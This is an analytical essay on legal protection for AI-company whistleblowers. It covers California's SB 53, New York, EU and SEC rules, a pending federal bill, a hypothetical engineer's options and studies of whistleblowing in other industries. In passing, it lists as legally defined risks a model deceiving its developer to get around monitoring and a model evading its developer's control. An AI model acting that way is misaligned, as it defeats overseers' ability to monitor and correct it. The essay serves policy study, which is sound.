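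That article doesn't show that the firings had no effect, because nobody knows how many people would otherwise have talked. Suppose 40 insiders at a company would normally speak to reporters over six months. If a dismissal silences 10 of them but a frightening new model leads 15 others to speak, the number rises to 45 even though the dismissal worked. The Axios sources also came from two companies, only one of which had just fired people over a leak.

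The firings may instead have changed whom staff talk to. Korbak and Balesni got into trouble over contacts with named outsiders that they considered part of their jobs. An employee who decides such contacts are dangerous might say nothing or talk to a journalist who promises anonymity. Evaluators can often see the logs and question the employee's colleagues, but journalists usually can't. If employees talk to reporters instead of evaluators, the public could read more about unreleased models but have less reason to believe it.

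OpenAI's new agreements with evaluators could have a similar effect, whatever the company intended. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say that OpenAI refused. This guards against publishing gossip, but an employee with a complaint about her managers would have to expect them to find out.

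Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship and reached an agreement with METR in November, but the first assessment covers only one large training run, less than METR had proposed. All three researchers called the arrangements a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni says evaluators were already negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, so the narrow terms may have had little to do with the firings.

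OpenAI could measure some of the effect by counting, before and after 1 October, how many safety concerns staff submitted through its internal channels and how many employees agreed to speak to evaluators when asked. A fall in submitted concerns would be ambiguous, because OpenAI was also tightening its safeguards and staff may have had less to report. A rise in refusals to speak to evaluators would be clearer evidence of an effect.

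## What whistleblower law protects when the secret is an unreleased model

California's SB 53 had been in force for nine months when OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026. It probably would not have covered the conversations that Korbak and Balesni say got them into trouble, because they had talked to evaluators and safety researchers outside the company, and SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company. Whistleblower laws protect a disclosure only if they cover the person making it, its subject and its recipient. An employee also needs to know what she would have to prove if her employer punished her, and what she could win.

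The case of Ines, the engineer at the invented company Tarn, shows how these rules differ. Suppose she works in California, outside Tarn's safety team, and knows one of three things about an unreleased model:

- In the threshold case, the model has passed a level of hacking ability that Tarn itself defined as dangerous. Tarn has restricted access as its own rules require, so nothing illegal has happened, but Ines thinks the restrictions are too weak.
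- In the false-statement case, Tarn's website says that it monitors all internal use of its strongest models, and Ines knows that the monitors have been off since January.
- In the surprise case, the model is simply far stronger than outsiders think. It has passed no threshold, and Tarn has said nothing about it.

### California's SB 53

The whistleblower protections in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI had also passed the revenue threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other companies have probably joined them since, but developers seldom publish how much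 computing power they use, so outsiders can't always tell which employers the law covers.

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team, so Ines can't be sure it covers her. The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers.

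Earlier drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 introduced the narrower definition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, later said he could not recall the details of those changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information.

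A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. A billion-dollar fall in the company's share price does not count. LawAI interprets the law as also excluding cyberattacks directed by a human, however large.

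Employees covered by the law may report a danger that lies entirely in the future. The San Francisco Public Press seems to misread the law when it concludes that it barely protects anyone who speaks up before harm occurs. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened, but they only help define which employees the law covers. LawAI has a more convincing worry, that AI risks are too new to quantify reliably, so an employee may not know whether the danger she sees threatens more than 50 people.

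An older section of California's Labor Code protects any employee, in any industry, who reports a violation of the law. SB 53 made that section much more useful to AI staff by turning some safety promises into legal duties. A large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own published safety framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban on false statements exempts reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

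If Tarn dismissed Ines after a protected report, she would have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. Tarn would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden on the employer would help the employee in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where only the company knows how it treated other people who broke the same rules. Ines could also ask a court to block the dismissal during her case, and the judge would have to consider whether the dismissal might frighten her colleagues into silence.

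Lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower could win damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's advice to employers, says she could. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law, SB 53, for leaving out compensatory and punitive damages. SB 53 provides for legal fees and court orders and preserves remedies under other state laws, so any damages would probably have to come from those laws. The state can also fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to LawAI. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million a year.

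Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone the report accuses. LawAI points out two weaknesses. If only a few people can use the channel, the company may be able to work out who wrote a report. And an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but "reasonable cause" for her belief to win a retaliation claim, so the company could identify and punish someone who was sincere but had thin evidence without breaking this part of the law.

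### New York, the European Union and the SEC

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it relies on the state's existing whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, to protect AI staff. Section 740 covers current and former employees and many independent contractors. They can report a violation, or a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths required.

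Under New York's general whistleblower law, employees can report to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress and its members. Before going to a public body, they normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, unless the danger is imminent and serious or they expect the employer to destroy evidence. Employees who win can get their jobs back, lost pay and, in the worst cases, punitive damages. The law covers more people at AI companies, and smaller dangers, than the California law written specifically for AI workers.

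The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum rules that each member state puts into its own law. It has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, shareholders and job applicants, and it protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of the report. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. If the employer then treats that person badly, it has to prove that the report was not the reason.

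The directive is the only one of these laws that protects some disclosures to the press. An employee can go public if she has told the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if telling the authorities would probably achieve nothing or expose her to retaliation. The 2024 right-to-warn letter has a similar last-resort principle but sets no deadline.

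The directive protects much less when the model is unreleased. It covers only reports of breaches, including likely future ones, and most of the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the European market. The European Commission expects developers of the most capable models to manage risks throughout development, so a model that Tarn planned to sell in Europe might come under the rules before its release. If Tarn kept the model only for its own work, the act might never apply to it.

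SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids companies to impede anyone from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too, and the SEC can fine a company for an agreement's wording alone. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 although the SEC had not found anyone the agreement had silenced.

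SEC protections help an AI employee only if she has grounds to think her company misled investors. A related law lets people who report to the SEC sue for double their lost pay if their employer retaliates, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it doesn't cover someone who has only told her manager. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can also pay the person who gave it 10% to 30% of the money collected.

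### The pending federal bill

In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, two other Republican senators and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would cover current and former employees and contractors at companies of any size. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with the power to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The list does not include journalists or external evaluators such as METR.

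The bill covers an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal technology at or beyond the state of the art. It also covers an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Bullock and Arnold consider the protection for reporting dangers the bill's most important feature, because an employee would not have to identify a broken law.

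Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to its wording on responding appropriately, because an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that her employer had handled it badly, and the employer could cite almost any response as a defence. They add that the bill covers only federal violations, although states have passed most of the laws on AI safety. The bill would not protect an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 unless the same conduct also broke federal law or involved a qualifying danger.

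A whistleblower would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity because courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested shares. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year, loses $3 million in unvested shares when her company fires her, and takes 18 months to find another job. Double back pay would bring her $1.2 million. If a court did not count the shares, she would still be $2.4 million worse off than if she had stayed silent and kept her salary and shares.

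The bill has had trouble getting a vote. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

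Other bills could change what staff can report. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which included whistleblower protections. They later split it into 11 bills. A separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the strongest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). These would become federal duties, so Grassley's bill would protect people who reported breaches.

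As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also replace state frontier safety laws with federal ones. A California employee could then lose the right to report a breach of SB 53's duties, though the state's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she told a government agency about a breach of federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws. Three other House members had published only an outline of their proposal, the SAFE AI Act. Whistleblowers cannot yet rely on any of these bills.

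### What Ines could safely report

The table lists the people to whom Ines could report with legal protection. It assumes that she works wherever each law applies.

| Law | Threshold case | False-statement case | Surprise case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Manager, state attorney general or federal authority, but only if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic | Manager or any government agency, whatever her job | Nobody |
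| New York | Manager, regulator or Congress, if the danger is substantial and specific | Manager, regulator or Congress, if the statement breaks a law or hides such a danger | Nobody |
| European Union | Nobody, unless a breach of the AI Act is likely | Manager or EU and national authorities, and the press as a last resort, if the statement reveals a breach | Nobody |
| SEC rules | Nobody | The SEC, if Tarn misled investors | Nobody, in most circumstances |
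| Federal bill (not yet law) | Manager, regulator or Congress, if Tarn responded badly to the danger | Manager, regulator or Congress, if the statement breaks federal law or hides a danger that Tarn is neglecting | Manager, regulator or Congress, but only about weak security |

Ines's position is least certain in the threshold case. A company may set its threshold low as an early warning, so a model that crosses it isn't necessarily dangerous. To use SB 53, she would need evidence that the model could cause a catastrophe, such as a test in which it broke into a simulated power grid without help. If a court decided she was not a covered employee, SB 53 would not protect even a report to her manager, because Tarn has broken no law. New York's law would require less of her, since she would not need to predict 50 casualties.

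Her position would be stronger if Tarn broke its own published framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal. Suppose the framework says two people will approve each use of a model above the threshold, and staff stop getting those approvals. Any employee could then tell the attorney general. Staff have reason to read their company's framework closely, because a broken promise is easier to report than a danger. Many frameworks are too vague for this to help much.

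Ines would be best protected if she reported the false statement. She would need reasonable cause to believe that Tarn's claim was materially false and concerned catastrophic risk, and the monitoring records could give her that cause. LawAI notes that SB 53 lets employees correct a company's public claims about safety, though only by telling the authorities. If Ines told a reporter in California instead, Tarn could dismiss her and sue her for breach of confidentiality. In Dublin she could go to the press if the authorities had missed their deadline.

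Her protection is uncertain if she reports the false statement to Congress. California's general law protects people who give information to a public body conducting an inquiry, so she could answer questions from a committee investigating Tarn, but an unprompted letter to a senator might not count. In the threshold case, SB 53 lets covered employees report to a "federal authority", and LawAI thinks this undefined term may exclude members of Congress. The question already matters because Senator Chuck Grassley says AI whistleblowers have come to him, according to his office's *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During a Starting Point Interview*.

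None of these laws protects Ines if she reveals only that the model is much stronger than people think. A company is usually free to keep an achievement secret, and its investors can rarely complain unless the silence made one of its statements misleading. The federal bill does cover security, so if Tarn kept the model on a poorly protected server, she could report that, and would probably have to explain why anyone would want to steal it.

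Most of the leaks that told the public about unreleased models revealed no crime or danger. This is true of what employees said about Orion's disappointing gains and of most of what Reuters' sources said about Q*. Better whistleblower laws would not have protected these disclosures, so such laws are unlikely to produce many more stories about what the next model can do.

Trade secret law also distinguishes wrongdoing from other secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people are not liable for giving a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Ines could therefore hand over the monitoring records to prove the false statement. In the threshold case she suspects no violation, so this immunity would not apply. SB 53 would stop Tarn from using a contract to block a protected report,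 but it doesn't give employees immunity from a trade secret lawsuit. If Tarn sued, Ines could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, and a court would have to decide.

### Why regulators may learn more than the public

The public may hear nothing after Ines reports to California's attorney general, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary, but it can include only anonymous, combined information and no trade secrets. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, federal officials or other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security.

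A safe way to report to officials can also reduce the number of people who talk to reporters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten employees know about a serious problem and each has a 20% chance of telling a journalist. The chance of at least one press leak is 89%. If a new law leads half of the would-be leakers to tell a regulator instead, each person's chance drops to 10%, and the chance of a press leak falls to 65%.

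This would also make silence in the press less reassuring. If no story appeared, a reader who had thought there was a 30% chance of a hidden problem could lower it to about 4% before the law, but only to 13% afterwards, assuming that nobody leaks false claims. The law might still be a great improvement, because officials can demand logs that a journalist will never see, and some people who would have stayed silent may come forward.

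Officials may not be able to do much with what they learn. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal agency clearly has jurisdiction over such risks. In the threshold case, Ines could follow the rules and find that the only people she was allowed to warn had no power to act. If she then went to the press, nothing in US law would protect her.

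Congress is more likely than a regulator to make a report public, because its members can hold hearings, write open letters and talk to reporters. The 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts reached the press that way. A law that protects reports to Congress therefore affects how much the public learns, even if it does not protect reports to journalists. Court cases can also make information public, since a whistleblower who sues may have to describe part of what she reported.

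### The case for wider coverage and rewards

Contractors and external evaluators may see evidence that few employees see. METR staff now work inside Anthropic, and Apollo staff work inside OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues explain that if an evaluator noticed a company reporting only its most reassuring test results to a regulator, she might have no protection under the federal bill, because she works for the evaluation organisation and may have no employment relationship with the AI company. They recommend covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

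Sayidali and colleagues cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as a warning. It protected staff who reported fraud at publicly traded companies, but the Labor Department read it narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered contractors' employees. Sayidali and colleagues argue that legislators already know how AI companies keep insiders quiet and should not wait for a disaster before writing a better law.

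Gitau and colleagues also want protection for people who help a colleague report, for employees whose visas depend on their jobs, and for public disclosure if other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. They would ban agreements that discourage reports, as the SEC does. Courts would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. The government could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $500 million, compared with $10,000 in California.

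Rewards could help make up for lost shares. Grassley's bill offers none, as Legal 500 notes, though another federal law can pay whistleblowers who expose fraud against the government. An SEC-style reward is a share of a penalty, so Ines would get nothing in the threshold case, where the company has broken no law. Even for a violation of SB 53, the largest fine is $1 million, and 30% of that is $300,000, less than the estimated $2 million Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

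Rewards also make a report weaker evidence that the person making it is sincere, because people can earn money from it. Kokotajlo's refusal was convincing partly because it could have cost him so much. The employee's sincerity matters less to an investigator, who can ask for the logs, but it would matter a great deal if she then repeated her claim to a newspaper without the evidence.

### The case against

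Companies worry most about trade secrets. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualify for protection, many more might use it unfairly. An employee who expected a poor performance review in March could file a weak report in February, and a 90-day presumption would then make her harder to dismiss. Laws can reduce this problem by requiring whistleblowers to have a reasonable belief in what they report, and SB 53 lets companies discipline staff for unrelated conduct. Some managers would probably still keep employees who deserved dismissal, to avoid the cost of defending a lawsuit.

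The risk of foreign intelligence services obtaining a report is a stronger reason for caution. A report about an unreleased model might describe its abilities, its weaknesses and where the company stores it. Grassley's bill would protect someone who gave that information to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and it does not require a secure channel. Intelligence agency staff generally have to take urgent concerns through an inspector general before going to the congressional intelligence committees. A similar route for the most sensitive AI reports would reduce the risk, but it would also give officials more chances to bury a report.

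Secrecy can also make theft easier. An engineer who sees that a company is guarding its strongest model badly may be the only person willing to tell the government, so the federal bill protects reports of security lapses even if nobody has stolen anything.

Mistaken alarms would also increase if more people could report. They do less harm at a regulator than in a newspaper, where a company may have to publish details that help its rivals in order to correct the story. But this is true only if the regulator's staff have the expertise to judge the reports. California's law does not guarantee that its agencies will have that expertise, and LawAI recommends that they hire or borrow it.

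The objections about secrecy and false alarms are therefore much stronger against protecting disclosures to the press than against letting more people talk to regulators. A contractor who tells the attorney general about a false safety statement reveals no more than an employee who does the same. The case for protecting press disclosures is strongest when officials have had the evidence and done nothing, and this is the main situation the European directive covers. But an employee often can't tell whether a silent regulator is ignoring her or still investigating, so the directive requires authorities to give her feedback within the same three or six months.

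## What studies of other industries show about whistleblower protection

California's protections for AI whistleblowers took effect in January 2026, and no study appears to have measured whether they changed how many employees report or how accurate the reports are. Such a study would be hard to do yet because the law covers few companies, employees' reports to the attorney general are confidential, and the first public summary isn't due until 2027. The nearest evidence comes from research on corporate fraud.

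In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) draw lessons for AI from whistleblower cases in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They conclude that an AI whistleblower programme would work better if it paid rewards, protected people who report, accepted anonymous reports, had enough staff and money, and advised people who were still deciding whether to report. Because everyone in their set had blown the whistle, the cases can show what whistleblowers wanted and went through, but not how many more people would have spoken under different rules. To learn that, researchers have to compare people who had a protection or reward with similar people who didn't.

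### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked for the person or organisation that first brought each fraud to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and dropped those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the chain of events that exposed it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press calls the whistleblower.

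In about 30% of cases, the company's own management or board revealed the fraud. Of the other 152 frauds, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%.

The figure for employees is probably too low. The researchers credited a newspaper only if its article didn't attribute the discovery to any source, named or unnamed, but a reporter can rely on an employee without mentioning a source. The data also exclude frauds that nobody discovered, so they can't show what share of all wrongdoing employees reveal.

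Three of the 17 journalists who exposed a fraud (18%) were promoted within a year, and none were demoted. Among 154 colleagues in similar jobs at the same publications, 10% were promoted and 12% were demoted. With only three promotions, the higher promotion rate is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that exclusives help reporters' careers.

Employees did much worse. Of the 27 who exposed a fraud, 37% hid their identity. Of the 17 whose names became public, 14 said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. About a third of the named employees seem to have wanted to avoid legal liability for the fraud, and 29% were suing for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the employers being sued had punished an internal complaint or the employees had gone public in revenge. Outsiders face the same difficulty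 with OpenAI's dismissals, although the fraud allegations in this sample had all survived at least some legal scrutiny.

### A weak test of legal protection

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected staff who reported fraud and required publicly traded companies to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for complaints about accounting. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 18% of the frauds that came to light before the law and 13% of those that came to light after it, so they saw no sign that protection had encouraged people to speak up.

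The comparison uses employees' share of exposed frauds, which can fall even if employees expose just as many. Suppose employees expose 18 of 100 frauds before a law and another 18 afterwards, but auditors find 20 more than before. The total rises to 120, and the employees' share drops to 15%. Something like this may have happened, because the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period. Congress had changed the rules for auditors at the same time and given the SEC more money. The study also covers only about two years after the law, and it would miss any fraud that a company fixed after an anonymous complaint.

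Job protection might still achieve little. It doesn't stop colleagues from shunning a whistleblower or managers from passing her over for promotion, and it is worthless if the fraud bankrupts the company. Enforcement can also be weak. An article in FREE Policy Briefs describes how regulators fined a British chief executive £642,000, a small fraction of his pay that year, for trying to identify a whistleblower. The article argues that protection may need to be combined with financial rewards.

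### What rewards do

The United States has long paid some whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the government can keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Rewards are less common in Europe, and the EU's whistleblower directive doesn't require them. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a survey of the law and research, reports that economic theory predicts rewards will strengthen incentives to expose misconduct but also have unwanted side effects.

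Dyck and colleagues tested the effect of rewards by comparing industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so fraud there often qualifies for a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. But health care may differ in other ways. For instance, billing clerks may see fraud more directly than staff at a software company.

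The researchers also found that frivolous lawsuits were no more common in health care, and took this as evidence that rewards don't encourage false accusations. But they counted only weak suits by shareholders, and an employee's baseless tip may never lead to one.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has a stronger design. American federal appeals courts each cover a group of states, and rulings by three of them in 1994, 2002 and 2007 raised what a whistleblower could expect to earn under the False Claims Act. The study compared how lawsuits changed in the courts bound by each ruling with how they changed elsewhere, using more than 5,000 cases filed between 1994 and 2012. This comparison removes any national trend that affected all the courts equally.

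The rulings increased the number of lawsuits by 6.9%. Justice Department investigations lasted 36.5% longer, and the share of cases the department joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. If higher rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, both shares should have fallen. The researchers found no drop in filings elsewhere, which suggests that the increase did not come from whistleblowers moving cases to the courts with better terms.

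The evidence on the quality of claims is less convincing than the evidence on their number, because the rulings could change how cases ended even if the claims were no better. The 1994 ruling limited the Justice Department's power over settlements in cases it had not joined, which made it easier for a whistleblower and a company to settle. Dey and colleagues note that the department might respond by joining more cases to oversee those settlements. Larger possible penalties could also justify longer investigations. The data also leave out roughly 2,500 lawsuits from the period that were still secret.

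Whistleblowers in this study fared better than those in the fraud sample. The researchers compared them with colleagues of the same gender and similar age in similar jobs, and estimated their incomes from the neighbourhoods where they lived. In the long run, whistleblowers earned about $6,500 (8.6%) less a year. The expected reward was around $140,000, which would replace more than 20 years of the lost income. But that is an average, and fewer than 30% of the lawsuits led to a settlement, so most whistleblowers probably received nothing.

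Rewards and reports may also discourage wrongdoing. Chicago Booth describes research by Heemin Lee which found that state versions of the False Claims Act and the SEC's reward programme can help to deter fraud at the companies they cover. Dey and colleagues cite similar work by Berger and Lee, and a study by Wilde, as evidence that whistleblowing deters misleading accounts and aggressive tax avoidance. The main risk in studying companies that someone has already reported is that something other than the report caused the changes that followed. Such a company may replace its executives and hire stricter auditors because its share price has collapsed. A company reported in an unusually bad year would also probably look better the next year whatever its employees did.

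### Tips and awards at the SEC

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of them, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. California will have a similar problem when it starts publishing summaries of AI reports, because the number of reports can rise steeply without more people reporting.

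In fiscal 2025, the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, refused awards to 275, and barred five from the programme for repeatedly making frivolous claims. *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), a summary by the law firm Outten & Golden, gives $255 million for fiscal 2024. In one quarter early in fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August, total payments were running slightly ahead of 2025, but Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, found that the average award had never been smaller. Employees deciding whether to report now have less reason to expect a large payment than they did two years ago.

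With 48 award recipients and 27,000 tips, an award is unlikely, but these figures don't measure how accurate the tips are. An accurate tip about a small fraud earns nothing, nor does one about a case that investigators had already solved. Many of the 48 recipients probably sent their tips in earlier years.

### What happens when staff complain internally

When the three court rulings raised rewards under the False Claims Act, the share of whistleblowers who had complained inside the company first did not fall. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier version of the same research, reports this result, which is evidence against companies' frequent objection that rewards tempt staff to go straight to the government. Whistleblowers had complained internally first in only half of the cases. They were less likely to do so at companies with weak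 governance, which were also less likely to investigate a complaint and more likely to retaliate. Some of the people who skipped the internal channel may therefore have judged it correctly.

According to the lawsuits, most companies ignored the complaint. Companies tried to cover up the problem in 10% of cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. More than a third of the employees said the company had dismissed them, and only 21% reported no retaliation.

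These numbers come from employees who ended up suing, so they show internal channels at their worst. Suppose staff make 1,000 complaints and their companies properly fix 900 of the problems. If half of the other 100 people sue, the court records will contain 50 failures and no successes. To judge how well an internal channel works, researchers need a record of every complaint and its outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish totals for complaints and outcomes in their own channels without revealing anything about a model.

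### An experiment that varied protection

Researchers rarely know how much wrongdoing in real companies went unreported, or how many reports were false. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, avoided this problem by creating the wrongdoing in a laboratory. They had 648 people, nearly all students in Hamburg, play a game for money in groups of four. An employer could break a rule for profit, which harmed a bystander. An employee saw this and could ask a prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor didn't know whether the employer had broken the rule, and lost money by investigating an innocent one. The employer could then dismiss the employee.

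Some employees were productive and others weren't, and employers gained by replacing the unproductive ones. In one version nobody had protection, and in a second an employer could not dismiss anyone who had reported. The researchers meant the second version to imitate laws that require only a reasonable belief, as SB 53 does. A third version protected employees only if an investigation confirmed the report. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a report.

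| Who gets protection | Employee | Reported when the employer broke the rule | Reported when the employer did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Weaker | 76% | 23% | 3.3 |
| Nobody | Stronger | 64% | 14% | 4.6 |
| Anyone who reports | Weaker | 97% | 81% | 1.2 |
| Anyone who reports | Stronger | 89% | 38% | 2.3 |
| Those whose report proves true | Weaker | 92% | 19% | 4.8 |
| Those whose report proves true | Stronger | 80% | 5% | 16 |

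When everyone who reported was protected, a report from a weaker employee was almost no evidence of what the employer had done, because most weaker employees reported regardless. The share of all reports that were true dropped from 71% to 58%. Under the strictest rule, 76% of reports were true, and employees still reported most of the real wrongdoing.

Prosecutors became more sceptical when reporters were protected, investigating 93% of reports when nobody had protection but only 65% when every reporter did. The share of wrongdoing that went undetected rose from 29% to 38%, and employers didn't break the rule any less often. The 2017 version, *Whistle-Blower Protection*, blamed false reports for discouraging prosecutors. By 2020 the researchers had found that false reports couldn't be the whole explanation. Under the strictest rule, reports were more accurate than with no protection, yet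 prosecutors investigated only 79% of them. Prosecutors may have overestimated how often protected employees lied.

The game exaggerates some things. Employees faced no penalty for a false report, which can ruin a career in real life, and the researchers expect fewer false reports outside the laboratory. Protection was also perfect, unlike in the fraud cases. But the result did not depend entirely on employees who feared dismissal. When the researchers removed employers' reason to replace weaker staff, the rate of false reports was only 5% to 6% without protection but about half or more with it. In this version, employers of weaker staff did break the rule less often when employees had protection.

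Fewer experiments of this type have tested rewards. In another experiment, described by Mechtenberg and colleagues, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo found that financial rewards led to more reports, but their players could not make false ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether money makes the average report less accurate.

### More reports, but less reliable ones

Protection probably brings more reports if employees trust it. In the experiment, protection raised reporting of real wrongdoing among both types of employee. The field evidence is weaker, because the Sarbanes-Oxley comparison found no increase but could easily have missed one. The court rulings are good evidence that rewards modestly increase reporting.

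The effect on accuracy depends on how easily an employee can get protection. In the experiment, protecting everyone who reported made the average report less accurate, while protecting only those who proved right made it slightly more accurate. None of these studies measured this outside a laboratory. The research on rewards found no sign that quality fell, but rewards go only to people whose case succeeds, so they are more like the strictest rule in the experiment than like job protection.

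Protection can lead to more discoveries even if it makes reports less accurate, provided officials check enough of them. Suppose 40 of 100 employers break the rule, and half of the employees are of each type. At the rates in the table, there would be about 28 true reports and 11 false ones with no protection, and about 37 true and 36 false with protection for everyone who reports. Officials who checked every report would catch nine more wrongdoers with protection than without it. If they checked only 65% of the reports made with protection, they would catch about 24, slightly fewer than the 26 they would catch by checking 93% of the reports made without it.

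Newspaper readers who can't check a report would be worse off, because it would be right about half the time instead of 72% of the time. The experiment therefore strengthens the case for protecting reports to regulators more readily than disclosures to the press, as long as the regulators have enough staff to investigate.

### Fraud and AI danger

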